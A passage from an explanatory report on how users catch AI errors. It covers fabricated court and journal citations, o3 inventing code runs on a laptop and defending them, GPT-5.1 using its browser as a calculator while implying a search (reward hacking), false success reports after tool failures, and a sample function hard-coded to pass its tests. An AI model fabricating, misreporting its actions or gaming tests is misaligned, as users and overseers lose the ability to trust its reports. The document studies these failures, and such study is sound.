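In one of the paper's examples, an assistant trained on immediate approval falsely says that two of three products have 8K resolution. The customer can't see the error when reading the answer, but can after the television arrives. A reader may never discover an invented reference, because a bibliography looks the same whether or not the journal exists. S should therefore be lower for purchases, recipes and code than for background facts. The second premise is most plausible for errors that a reader can't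 recognise and that nothing later exposes.

### Silent failures that a person found

Some evidence comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a personal assistant that Wu designed and ran, and that one person used every day. The assistant is an agent system, software in which language models use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarise it and send the results through WhatsApp and Discord.

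Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system failed while every automated indicator showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, and 827 other checks of its rules and settings.

Roughly 70% of these silent failures came to light because a person read the output as a user would. One digest seemed shallow, for instance, and another analysis had not arrived. Wu began to set aside half an hour a week for this kind of reading, with no coding allowed, and it went on finding more than the automated checks did. (Wu also gave part of the reading to a language model.)

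Four of the incidents involved fabrication. In one, a fault filled a data file with error messages. A language model meant to find patterns in the data turned them into an analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this out as a routine digest. In another, a weekly review consisted of leftover headings because the language model had failed to run. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks, so reading the output as a user did not always reveal failures quickly.

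The study can't show that people are better than tests in general, because Wu included only failures that the tests had missed, so the tests' share was bound to be close to zero. The sample also contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so the 70% is a share of discoveries. The share of all silent failures that a person would notice must be lower. If another 22 had gone undiscovered, for example, it would be about 35%.

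Wu also studied just one system, and the person reading its output knew it far better than an ordinary user would. Wu acknowledges that the figure may reflect an "unusually attentive operator". Nobody had trained the models against these tests, so the incidents aren't errors that remained after such training. Many were ordinary software faults, such as a job that nobody had scheduled. The finding that still applies to reward-trained models is that a person who reads the finished product has information that tests of its parts lack, including what arrived yesterday and what a good digest looks like. If developers train a model on tests of this kind, the tests and the model's users are likely to miss different errors.

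### What users' corrections add

Users of ordinary chatbots also catch errors, and some of them point these out in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) investigated whether such corrections contain information that a language model couldn't work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they compared a model's revisions with and without the feedback.

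In their first design, the team planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. Another model wrote four wrong versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. The same model also wrote "user feedback" explaining how to fix each error.

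The second design used 1,000 cases from real conversations. One language model searched the conversations for messages in which users objected to an answer or corrected it. Another removed objections that were matters of taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and kept those that would apply to anyone with the same question.

In both designs, a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) revised the answers, and a stronger model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

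| Cases and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% | 19 |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 27 |

The gain on planted errors, which the paper describes as 9% to 32% more cases, was 9 to 32 percentage points. Even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong, much like a thumbs-down, raised the fixed share of planted errors by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

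The gain on planted errors shows how useful a correct complaint is, but not whether users would make one, because whoever wrote the feedback had planted the error and knew exactly where it was. The real conversations contain users' own objections, but the automated verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem are less reliable there. When people checked those verdicts, agreement was 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample of real conversations also leaves out every conversation in which the user noticed nothing, so it can't be used to estimate S.

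Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the question and both revisions, and asked which was better. For planted errors and the larger model, Gemini surprisingly chose the revision made without feedback more often (38% of the time) than the one made with feedback (27%), and called the rest ties. Gemini may have been right, since both revisions had often fixed the error and either could be better in other ways.

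The team therefore looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. With planted errors, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 55% of these cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. In real conversations, it did so in only 34% and 54%. The weak measurement may explain some of the judge's mistakes in real conversations, but it can't explain why the judge was wrong in 45% of the cases with planted errors for the larger model. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

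In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions of answers with planted errors. It picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could also fix the error without help, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. A model that can't find an error by itself is apparently also worse at recognising the corrected answer. This counts against the second premise when the rater is a language model, because some users do notice errors that such a judge misses. A developer who used the judge's preferences as a reward would sometimes train the model towards answers that still contain the mistake a user pointed out.

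## Confident fabrication

People can rarely tell from reading alone that a reference such as "Halvorsen and Pike (2014)" is invented, but they can soon find out by searching for it. Court filings are a good place to see what happens to such errors, because lawyers have a professional duty to check their references and their opponents have a strong reason to check them again.

### What counts as a fabrication

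A confident fabrication is a detail that the model invented and stated without any sign of doubt. A detail is invented if the model neither found it in a source nor learned it from one. Nobody can trace every detail back to a model's training text, so people test for invention by checking whether the thing exists. If no library or index lists the *Journal of Ward Medicine*, for example, they conclude that the model made it up.

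An honest mistake is wrong but not invented, as when the model repeats a web page's wrong year for a real article. A hedged guess shows doubt. If the model writes "there may be a study by someone called Halvorsen, but I'm not certain," the student has reason to look it up.

A lie here means a statement that the model's reasoning contradicts. OpenAI defines deception in much the same way, as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or its actions. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer and that users often can't see in full. The reference is a lie as well as a fabrication if that text reads "I don't know of a real study, so I'll make up a plausible one", but only a fabrication if the text treats Halvorsen and Pike as real. The student sees the same reference either way. A developer who read the chain of thought could catch the lie, but would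 learn little if the reasoning was as confident as the answer.

A citation is harder to classify when the source is real but does not support the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues, gives an example from the AI tool in Westlaw, a subscription database of court decisions. The tool cited *Doo v. Packwood*, a real California case, for the view that a ban on running a grocery store in a building could be unenforceable. The trial court had taken that view, but the cited decision reversed it. If the tool confused the two courts, it made an honest mistake in reading the source.

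*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what someone suing for defamation has to show. The case is real, but the decision contains nothing on that point. If a model wrote the sentence, it fabricated the ruling and attributed it to a real case. This kind of error is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist, because a reader who looks up the citation finds a real decision. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described AI research tools whose text "sounds reasonable" but whose cases don't support it.

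A correct answer with an invented reference also counts as fabrication. Suppose the model correctly says that nurses make more errors at night, but cites a study by Halvorsen and Pike that doesn't exist. A student who checked only the claim about nurses would find it confirmed, and would probably trust the reference more. Something similar happens in court. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks AI errors in legal cases, told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

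### Why a reader misses it

First, the invented item has the right form. Legal citations all follow the same pattern, so a model can easily produce one, and no lawyer knows every past case. Scientific references are much the same. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). All 18 closely matched the paper's narrow surgical subject, so a reader who went by format and topic would have accepted them.

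Reading a legal citation takes seconds, but checking it takes more work. The reader has to find the court decision, compare the name, volume and page, and read enough to see whether it supports the claim. Some decisions are easy to find only in subscription databases, which people without a lawyer usually can't use. An empty search result doesn't immediately show that a case is fabricated, because the case might be in another database or under a slightly different name.

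Checks also find invented citations less often as models improve. Liu and her co-authors had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A lawyer would find an invention in about one of every four citations from GPT-3.5, but in only one of every 81 from GPT-4o. If each check takes three minutes (an assumed figure), finding one invention would take about 12 minutes with GPT-3.5 and about four hours with GPT-4o.

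Even at the lower rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invention if inventions occurred independently (1 − 0.9877²⁰). The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because inventions tend to cluster. At that rate, it would be easy for a lawyer to stop checking. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which a lawyer is less likely to know already.

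Automated checking can take over some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave several models search tools to find them. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and caught 84.4% of the errors, but little more than half of the wrong page references. Its F1 score, which combines catching errors and avoiding false alarms, was only 55.0%. This implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false, so somebody would still have to check each one.

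Third, a fabricated citation doesn't cause a visible failure when someone uses it. A lawyer can file and argue a brief that cites a nonexistent case like any other, whereas a program that calls a nonexistent function usually stops with an error message.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

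Charlotin includes this case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database he has kept since 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

Many of the people involved, though not most, are professionals. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Courts named the AI tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases, so in many of the others they inferred from the errors that a chatbot was responsible. According to Charlotin's summary, one Indiana lawyer admitted using AI to draft several briefs and trusting the citations' "apparent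 credibility".

The database doesn't record who discovered each error, but this is often clear from the individual decisions. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which opposing lawyers found the problems in a brief that contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. In other cases the opponents missed the errors too. A California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free* were fabricated, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The other side apparently learned of this from the court. The judges fined the offending lawyer $10,000 and refused to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because they hadn't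 alerted the court to the fabrications, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*.

A lawyer who is warned about fabricated quotations can still miss others. In a May 2026 case, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana found seven quotations in a brief that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The lawyer had written the brief with Claude. After a law clerk caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times reports that the lawyer was fined $1,000 and ordered to take a three-hour course.

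Invented cases can get much further than this. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the California Court of Appeal's March 2026 opinion in *Campos & Munoz*, a dispute between former partners over custody of a dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two non-existent precedents, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, in a letter. The volume and page given for *Twigg* belong to a criminal case. Torres Campos's lawyer didn't object, and after losing the hearing in September 2024 drafted an order for the court that cited both cases against the lawyer's own client. The court commissioner approved the order.

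Torres Campos's side didn't point out that the cases were invented until the appeal, at least ten months later. Munoz's lawyer replied that both were "valid, published precedents" and blamed the other side's poor research. She added more references and an exact date for *Twigg*, which were also fictitious. She admitted that the decision didn't exist only when the court asked for a copy. She said she had assumed somebody had already checked the citations, because they were in the lower court's record. The appeal court fined her $5,000.

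It isn't certain that a chatbot invented *Twigg*. Munoz took it from a Reddit article that a friend sent her, and neither she nor her lawyer explained where the later details came from. So the case is better evidence of how people treat an invented source than of how a model behaves. Two lawyers and a commissioner accepted the citations, and each person who did made the next reader less likely to check.

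Even a correct warning may have no effect. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, a request for a protective order, the mother's lawyer promptly told the trial judge that the father's brief cited a fictitious case. The judge relied on the case anyway, in a passage copied from the brief, including a spacing error. An appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* (2026).

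Courts probably catch more fabrications than most other settings, because the opponent is usually paid to find fault, the judge has to give reasons, and real decisions are on record, so citations can be checked. The opponent may even recover the cost of checking. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. When a student submits an invented reference, there is no opponent to look for it, and the tutor may have too many essays to mark to check every source.

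### The cases nobody counts

The database contains only errors that someone discovered. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) lists three points at which cases drop out: many inventions go unnoticed, courts don't mention many of those that people do notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. The number of listed cases is therefore

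filings with inventions × share noticed × share mentioned in a decision × share of those decisions found

Nobody knows any of the three shares. If each were 50%, the 2,334 listed cases would represent about 19,000 filings, and if each were 20%, about 290,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but we can't tell from the number of discovered cases alone.

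The same selection distorts who appears to find the errors. A lawyer who spots an invented case in her own draft deletes it, and no court hears of it. The Louisiana law clerk's catch is on record only because the second draft was also faulty. Nearly every entry in the database involves an error the user missed, so the opponent or the judge usually found it. The database shows that professionals can overlook errors they could have checked, but not how often they do.

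Software can look up every reference in a scientific paper, so invented citations can be counted even when no reader notices them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Checks by preprint sites and journals had stopped only a fraction of them. Topaz's team searched 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented ones, in 2,810 papers. They counted a reference as invented only if its title was missing from all four databases they searched. Yin's audit also covered other fields and sites that host unreviewed papers, but the gap between the two results is wide enough to make the true number very uncertain.

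Both audits found a sharp rise in invented references. In Topaz's data, the rate went from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The Decoder reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Authors had submitted these papers under their own names, and in many cases reviewers and editors had read them too. The audits can't show which of the invented references came from a language model, and Topaz's team also mentions fraudulent paper mills as a possible cause.

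### How well people check facts when asked to

A fabricated citation may go unnoticed in court only because nobody checked it. But people can also miss errors when they are checking for them, as OpenAI found when it validated an automated grader for GPT-5 in August 2025. The grader, a language model with web access, picked out the factual claims in ChatGPT answers and marked the false ones as major or minor errors. People judged the same claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

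The 75% agreement is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the mix of true and false verdicts in its sample. If two checkers each marked a random 10% of claims as false, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they each marked a random half as false, they would agree 50% of the time. The inspection is more informative, although OpenAI gave no numbers for it and was judging its own grader. It suggests that people miss false claims even when they are given each claim separately and asked whether it is true. Users who read the whole answer for some other purpose presumably miss more.

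The inspection covered only disagreements, so nobody rechecked false claims that both the grader and a person had accepted. The people also judged only the claims that the grader had picked out. The grader may therefore have missed errors, and the rates it produced could be too low.

OpenAI used it on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on.

| Model | Share of claims that were false | Answers with at least one major false claim |
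|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

These 2025 figures from OpenAI include all kinds of factual errors, not only fabrications. GPT-5 thinking did much better than o3, but even the best of the four models made a major false claim in about one answer in 21, and a user could not tell from the table which answers were affected.

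### Whether newer models still invent sources

The closest newer figures are for invented references, and they conflict. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57% of its legal citations, about five times the rate of the best GPT-4o version. A later analysis, published in a blog post without peer review, covered 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 and used prompts that had exposed well-known faults in older ones. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Both results could be right, since they cover different models and kinds of source.

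The court cases also point to a decline. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The fourth-quarter figure is incomplete, and he may still add older decisions as he finds them, but the fall from the first quarter to the third is some evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim in June that such filings were growing steadily. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful since courts began to punish them.

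A less welcome explanation is that the remaining errors are harder to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that mistakes in AI-assisted legal work range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Anyone with access to the right volume can establish that *Twigg* isn't in it, but somebody has to read the decision in *Doo v. Packwood* to discover that it was decided the other way. If models stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the number of discoveries will fall faster than the number of errors.

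## Claims of tool use that never happened

A claim of tool use is harder for users to check than a citation. A student who doubts "Halvorsen and Pike (2014)" can look for it in a library catalogue. But if an assistant claims to have checked a ferry timetable, a traveller can't confirm that by looking at the timetable. Only the record of the session shows whether the assistant checked it, and few users see that record in full.

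### Missing tools, skipped calls and calls for show

A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Each run is a tool call, and the software can log it. A false tool claim can arise in three ways.

| What happened | Ferry example | What the session record contains |
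|---|---|---|
| The tool did not exist | The assistant says it rang the ferry office, but it can't make phone calls | No call, and no telephone among its tools |
| The tool existed, but the model did not call it | The assistant says it looked up the timetable, but it answered from memory | No call, although a search tool was available |
| The model called the tool for show | The assistant uses the browser to add 55 minutes to 10:40, then says it looked up the arrival time | A browser call that contains only a sum |

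A user who knows which tools the assistant has may notice when it claims to have used one it lacks, even without a record of its tool calls. She needs that record to detect a claim that the assistant used a tool it has but never called. If the assistant made a call only for show, she also has to read what the call contained.

Developers classify these claims differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses a category called "Lying About Tools", which includes both invented tool results and real ones that the model misstated. It has separate categories for claims to be working in the background and for claims to have possessions, contacts or experiences in the physical world. A model's claim that it rang the ferry office might fit more than one of these categories.

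### The laptop that o3 did not have

The best-known examples come from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab that tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. It published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code in these tests.

The team generated more than 1,000 conversations with o3. People wrote some of the prompts, and others came from "investigator agents", which are language models that talk to the model under test and try to bring out unusual behaviour. The team then searched the transcripts with its own software, Docent, which uses language models to find patterns in large collections of text.

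In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. The 71 cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the people and agents questioning o3 were looking for strange behaviour and pursued it when they found it.

When questioned, o3 often defended the claim at length. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number and then asked how o3 knew it was prime. The model said it had tested the number with a program, and supplied what looked like the program's output, including timings. But the number was divisible by 3. The model then blamed a typing error, and said it had generated a real prime but lost it because of a clipboard problem. It said it couldn't recover the number because it had already closed the program.

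All of these things happen to programmers, so each excuse sounds reasonable on its own. The user also had an unusually easy way to check the answer, since anyone can test a number for divisibility by 3 by adding up its digits. If the number had been prime, the claim about the program would have been just as false, but the user would have had little reason to challenge it.

### Why a model might invent its actions

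Transluce proposed several causes as hypotheses, because it couldn't see OpenAI's training data or rewards. Some apply to language models in general: models invent facts after pretraining, raters may reward confident answers, and models tend to go along with a user who assumes they can do something. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may also act as if it has the tool when it doesn't.

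But Transluce found similar claims in o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, so it looked for causes specific to reasoning models. One possible cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer, which favours a guess over "I can't run code here" for the same reason that Kalai and colleagues gave for benchmarks. Pretending to run a program might also help the model organise its work, in which case training would reinforce the habit.

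Another possible cause is that o3 lost access to its earlier reasoning, because the software removed each chain of thought before the user's next message. When the user asked how o3 had found the prime, the model could read its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it had to produce a plausible account of what it had done. This would explain the excuses better than it explains the original claim, which the model wrote while its reasoning was still available.

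A simpler possibility is that the model imitates people. Someone who recommends a café might truthfully write that they called to check the menu, and a model that has learned from such text can write the same sentence without having called. Some of these claims seem to gain the model nothing, such as saying that a job of a few seconds took all afternoon, and imitation explains those more easily than reward does. Reward may still explain why such claims survive training, if the judge sees only the finished answer and favors answers that say somebody checked.

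Unlike the version in these tests, the released o3 could browse the web and run Python, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025). A model that can run code has less need to pretend that it did, but it can still claim to have run code without doing so. Users soon found the released version claiming to have taken actions that none of its tools could perform.

### Answers written before the tool runs

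The surrounding software can also cause false tool claims. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In 0% to 42.5% of sessions, depending on the model, the model reported tool results although no tool had run. Gurram treats these figures as minimums because the simple rules used to detect such cases may have missed some.

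The main reason was how the software handled final answers. A model would request the weather in Mumbai, for example, and then continue straight to a final answer with an invented temperature. The software gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the session without running the request. Software that stops the model after each request and waits for the tool would prevent this fault, however the model was rewarded in training. The models were mostly from 2023 to 2025 and all used the same software, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

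Gurram's study also shows how people judge such reports. Three annotators marked 100 sessions as correct or incorrect. Their only reference for each answer was a task description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram compared their majority verdicts with those of an automatic checker that had access to the correct results and a record of which tools had run. The checker could check 85 of the sessions and marked 61 of them as wrong. The annotators rejected 48 of those 61 and approved 13. In eight of the 13, the model had run no tool and had only described a plausible result.

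The annotators were unanimous on 91 of the 100 sessions, partly because they all lacked the same information. They were not especially careless, and a fourth annotator given the same description wouldn't have helped much. A user who sees only the final answer is in a similar position. This supports the second premise, but only for raters who also can't read the log.

### A browser used as a calculator

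GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, produced a subtler version of the behaviour, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. To give an invented example, a user asks what three nights in a hotel would cost. The assistant takes a price of €140 a night from memory, sends 3 × 140 to the browser, gets 420 and presents the total as something it found online. The arithmetic is correct, but the assistant never looked up the price.

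OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, classes this as reward hacking: earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A grader that gave credit for any use of the browser, regardless of what the model did there, would encourage this behaviour. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits better than imitation does, since people rarely open a web browser to pretend they are searching.

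Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI identified in about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. It was also the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.1. After the model had reached users with the fault, Williams and colleagues concluded that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

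Calculator hacking is a particular problem for careful users. Many people would take a "searched the web" label as proof that the assistant had looked something up. If the interface puts that label on every browser call, it will also appear on these calls, making the user more confident that the assistant ran a search when it didn't.

### What the user has to go on

Some interfaces show no log of tool calls, and others show only a summary. OpenAI's reasoning models can call tools in the middle of their chain of thought, and Williams and colleagues note that the raw chain of thought isn't publicly accessible. If a summary doesn't mention a search, it is hard to tell whether the model didn't search or the summary left the search out.

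Checking whether the answer is right doesn't help much either. Suppose an assistant says in 1,000 replies that it ran a search. It did search for 900 of them, and 98% of those answers are right. It answered the other 100 from memory, and 80% of those are right.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant searched | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Assistant did not search | 80 | 20 | 100 |
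| All | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

Before checking anything, the user should think there is a 10% chance that the model never ran the search it claims to have run. If she looks up the answer and finds that it is right, the chance falls only to 8.3% (80 of 962). If the answer is wrong, the chance rises to 53% (20 of 38), but the wrong answer is the more serious problem, and she may never ask about the search.

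A false claim of tool use can mislead a user about how far to rely on the next answer, even when the current answer is right and she might reasonably not care. A model that has memorized last year's ferry timetable will give the right times until the operator changes them, and a traveller who believes that the model looks them up has no reason to check again.

She can also ask the assistant whether it searched. Sometimes this works, but it can also lead to more detailed inventions, as in the conversation about the prime number. If the earlier reasoning is gone and the model has no access to a log, an honest answer would be that it doesn't know. An apology isn't conclusive either, since a model that tends to agree with users might apologise for skipping a search it had made.

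### What a checkable interface would show

Gurram's checker gives a good idea of what a user would need. It compared four things with what the task required: the tools the model called, the inputs the software actually ran, any changes that resulted (such as a new calendar entry) and whether the tool results supported the values in the answer. An interface could give users most of the same information:

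- which tools ran, with a clear statement when none did;
- the exact input to each call, so that 3 × 140 doesn't pass for a search;
- the result as the tool returned it, including any error;
- what the call changed;
- a link from each claim in the answer to the call that supports it.

Users can easily overlook that no tool ran, because many interfaces display a label when a search takes place and nothing when it doesn't. The record of tool use also has to come from the software that runs the tools, because a record written by the model would be another unverified claim.

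A green tick for each completed call would not be enough to reveal fabrication. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) made tools return unusable results in 1,024 test cases and counted how often models asserted a value that the result didn't support or refused with an invented excuse. The models never did this when the tool returned an error, but they did it in up to 45.3% of cases when the tool returned an "ok" status with a damaged, outdated or empty value. In those cases, the user would see a successful call in the log and would have to open the result to discover that it was unusable.

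Models don't always report even explicit errors honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. Each model received three different instructions, and people marked the 3,600 replies. A reply counted as a false success if the model claimed without evidence that an action, check or task had succeeded.

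| Instruction to the model | False success | Invented detail | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| State status, evidence, limitation and next action separately | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

In four-fifths of the tasks behind the 22.8% figure, the user put some pressure on the model. This may explain why the figure seems to contradict the finding by Sethi and colleagues that models behave honestly after an error message. In the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, false success reached 85% when the user insisted on a choice between given options, and it was also common when the user wanted the failure concealed. Otherwise it was close to zero, and the models usually admitted that the tool had failed.

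The four-part reply is simple to add, and it makes a missing search easier to see because the model has to write something under "evidence". But the model still fills in the form itself. Every task tested involved a failed tool, so a model that always reported failure would never have falsely claimed success. Nobody tested whether the format leads models to report failure when the tool has worked. The format would be a sensible addition to a log, but it couldn't replace one.

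Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and few users will read a complete log of them. The log's most useful part would therefore probably be the link from each claim to its source, since a user could check the one claim that matters to her.

### The users who caught o3

However, some people noticed o3's fabrications within days of its release and publicly complained about them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their posts in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*.

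David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal. After eight seconds, the model claimed to have made several phone calls to confirm details about a branch of the café chain Blue Bottle. Albert Didriksen asked o3 how often reserve candidates for a Fulbright grant go on to receive one, and it told him about a third. When he asked for sources, it listed some that included private chats and question sessions it claimed to have attended in person.

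Other users caught inventions that weren't about tools. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and forecasting, found a sentence in a draft email about something he had never done. He noticed three clearly false inventions in about ten hours of use. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, found that o3 had made up details about Airbnb hosts, and the model admitted it when he asked. Another user read the displayed reasoning and found a plan to fabricate the answer to a puzzle. An OpenAI employee replied in the same discussion that the company was working on the problem.

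So users can catch this kind of failure, and the developer can hear about it. In each of these posts, the user could reject the claim without seeing any record of the session, because nobody can make several phone calls in eight seconds, a chatbot can't attend a meeting in person, and Wildeford knew what he had and hadn't done. When a model that can look at websites claims to have looked at one, the user has no such clue. The complaints are good evidence that users notice absurd claims, but almost no evidence of whether they notice plausible ones.

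These users were also unusual. Several work on AI or write about it, and they were trying out a new model knowing what such models tend to get wrong. Transluce's report may have alerted some of them. They also had followers who would enjoy a story about imaginary phone calls. A skipped search is less interesting to post about, even if someone notices it. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, said o3's readiness to act on its own made its work harder to check, especially for non-experts.

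Less suspicious users can take much longer to stop trusting the model. One of Mowshowitz's readers spent about 90 minutes following o3's instructions for a routine task in some software. The model described buttons and documentation that didn't exist. Whenever the reader objected, it apologised, said it had been thinking of an older version and invented new steps. The task turned out to be impossible. The reader could check every instruction against the screen and noticed each missing button, but kept trusting the next answer.

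Mowshowitz wrote in a post that o3 lied to other people but didn't seem to lie to him, and that he considered himself very good at spotting lies. He added that just after he sent off the post, o3 made up an answer to his question about summer camps.

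## Code written to pass its tests, and false reports of finished work

A traveller can't see whether an assistant really opened a ferry timetable, but a programmer who doubts an assistant's code can run the tests. Test special-casing, where the assistant writes code to satisfy those particular tests, defeats this check because the programmer sees them pass and is reassured. But people keep running the code, so somebody may still find the fault months later.

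### A sorting function that knows three answers

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and supplies tests for three inputs: [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and an empty list. The assistant writes:

```python
def sort_list(items):
    stored = {
        (3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
        (5, 4): [4, 5],
        (): [],
    }
    return stored.get(tuple(items), items)
```

The function looks for the list among three stored answers and, if it isn't there, returns the list unchanged. All three tests pass, but a fourth input, [9, 7, 8], comes back unsorted. Any list that was already in order comes back correct, which makes the fault harder to notice in use.

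An honest attempt can also pass these tests and be wrong. The line `sorted(items, key=str)` passes all three, but it compares numbers as text, so it puts 10 before 9. This is accidental overfitting, in which the code follows a general rule that happens to fit the tests, without referring to them.

An assistant can also make its code pass by weakening or deleting a test. A reviewer can see that change in the test file, whereas special-casing leaves the file unchanged.

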